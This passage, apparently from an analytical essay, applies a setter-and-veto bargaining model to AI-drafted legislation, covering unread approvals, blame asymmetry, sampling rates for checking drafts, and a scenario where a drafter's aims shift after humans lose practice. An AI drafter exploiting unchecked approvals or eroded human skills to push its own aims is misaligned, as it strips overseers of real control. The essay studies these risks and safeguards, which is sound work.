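AI could either reduce or increase the work of drafting a counterproposal. It lets a resident with no legal training produce one in minutes, but it can also create work for the people who repair bad drafts. Stan, summarising a Politico investigation, reports that the House Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers prepare bills, is struggling with AI-written drafts. One person who had advised the office said that fixing these drafts took longer than writing the bills from scratch.

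This burdens the office, but it isn't evidence that AI controls the agenda, because the lawyers are still changing the text. If starting again is quicker, a lawyer who is free to discard the draft has lost little. There is also no clear sign that AI has eroded their skills. The attorneys' average experience has fallen by 22 percent since the 116th Congress, but their number has grown by 59 percent, so recent hiring probably explains much of the fall. A California lawmaker wants to ban AI drafting of state laws, according to APR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used to write* (2026). A ban would keep people in practice but would also deprive them of the counterproposals that AI makes easier to draft.

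The right to amend does little to help when nobody thinks of the alternative. In the 1978 model, the voter at 100 knows that a budget of $100 million is possible but can't vote for it. Boudreaux describes a worse case, in which people never learn what the AI left out. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) adds that AI systems can define what a decision is about, for example by turning need into a predicted cost. A committee could then amend the cost threshold without discussing whether cost was a good measure of need.

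Refusing a proposal can also hurt the veto holder. Niu points out that an official who overrides an AI and turns out to be wrong takes the full blame, while one who follows it can blame the system. Suppose the veto holder's ideal is 50, the status quo is 40, and she loses 5 points to blame and delay if she refuses. She will accept anything up to 65, which is 15 from her ideal, although the status quo is only 10 away. Her veto therefore no longer guarantees her an outcome as good as the status quo.

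If she approves everything unread, a drafter at 90 can propose 90. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) makes the related point that, with software assistants, getting to decide whether to use an AI-made draft doesn't by itself give a person control over what the draft does.

The player with the veto doesn't have to read every draft. With the fallback at 40, the drafter can safely get 60. If it proposes 90 instead, it gains 30 points when she doesn't check and loses 20 when she does, because she then refuses it. The drafter does better to propose 60 if she checks more than 60 percent of drafts and it can't tell which ones. AI might make that much checking practical. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* suggests that AI could help voters decide on hundreds of ballot items, far more than they could study with printed guides. This would help only if the voter's AI were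 independent of the drafter's.

Niu proposes several safeguards that fit the setter model. A log of the sources a system found but left out would make missing options easier to notice. Requiring a reason for each approval would make it less convenient to approve drafts unread. A compulsory counter-argument would resemble a rival proposal, though a weak one if the same system wrote both theYes case and the counter-argument.

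### A drafter that shares people's aims

AI drafting can still be good for the veto holder if the drafter's preferences are close to hers. With the status quo at 20, her ideal at 50 and an AI drafter at 52, she ends up 2 points from her ideal, compared with 30 under the status quo. If the AI replaced a human drafter at 80, she is much better off, even if she never refuses anything.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this objection, arguing that refusing to hand over decisions to aligned AI could be a serious mistake because people can be selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and aligned AI could be better on every count. It also suggests that people could each have an AI that represents their political interests, and that they would have time to notice a gradual problem and respond.

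An aligned drafter can still leave people exposed if its aims change later. Suppose a system that aims for 50 drafts everything for six years, and the fallback drops by 5 points a year, from 40 to 10, as people lose practice. Nobody suffers during those years. But if a new owner or a new version then changes the drafter's aim to 90, it can get 90. It could have got only 60 if people had kept their skills. The objection that people can respond in time depends on the fallback not getting worse while the drafter is still aligned.

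*Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (2023) offers some support for the idea that helpful systems can narrow people's options. In its simulations, an AI suggests the action it calculates to be best and slightly changes that action's value. The simulated people lost many of their options unless the AI also avoided suggestions that would reduce their future choices. The simulations assume that suggestions change the value of actions, so they show what this influence could lead to but not how strong it is in real life.

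People may also have good reason to give up a veto. In the earlier example of a setter who was probably an ally but might want something extreme, a veto reduced the veto holder's expected loss from 14.5 to 7.5. If using the veto properly takes more than 7 points' worth of effort per decision, she does better without it. That may be true for a hospital that lets software schedule its cleaning, but probably not for a parliament that stops reading its budget, because the extreme case would do far more harm there and members would find it harder to take the power back.
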